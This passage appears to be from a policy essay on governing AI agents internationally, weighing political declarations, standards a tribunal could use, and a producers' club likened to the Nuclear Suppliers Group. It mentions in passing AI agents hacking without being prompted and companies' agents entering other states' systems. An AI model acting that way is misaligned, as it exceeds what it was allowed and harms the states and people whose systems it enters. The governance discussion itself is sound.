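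A political declaration is much faster to agree than a treaty. The Paris Call was adopted at one meeting, after some preparation, and companies could sign it, which they cannot do with a treaty. Governments can also revise a declaration without going back to their parliaments. However, an injured state cannot bring a claim under a declaration.

It could still help with a claim under customary law. In the Barbados case, state A could defend itself by pointing to the lack of accepted international standards for supervising AI agents. If the G20 endorsed the British institute's standards in Manchester, that defence would be much weaker. A tribunal could use non-binding standards to decide what a careful government does, particularly if state A had endorsed them itself. The standards would have to be specific, such as "Test agents for unprompted hacking before release, and keep their records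 for a year", because wording like "manage risks responsibly" would not help a tribunal. Governments that fear claims may therefore press for vaguer wording.

The third option is a small club of states that produce AI. Even a club of only the United States and China would cover most frontier models. A club can meet in private, which makes it easier for members to discuss dangerous abilities, and it can change its rules quickly.

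The members of an AI club would be the states most likely to cause harm and to face claims, and the likely victims would be outside it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group shows the risks of such a club. Exporting countries formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Its guidelines have made sensitive equipment harder to buy, but many developing countries see it as a cartel, and in 2008 the members exempted India from their main rule after the United States lobbied for the exemption. An AI club could similarly keep the best models for its members in the name of safety.

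According to Paris Peace Forum (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, and several research institutes have proposed that states unable to compete alone pool their computing, data and talent to develop advanced AI. These states would depend less on the United States and China. However, their project would add another frontier developer, and they would need rules for the harm its agents might do to outsiders.

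A producers' club could deal with the worst of its unfairness fairly easily. Its members could promise to warn any state, member or not, when their companies' agents had entered that state's systems. OpenAI has already given Australia such a warning, though not until September.
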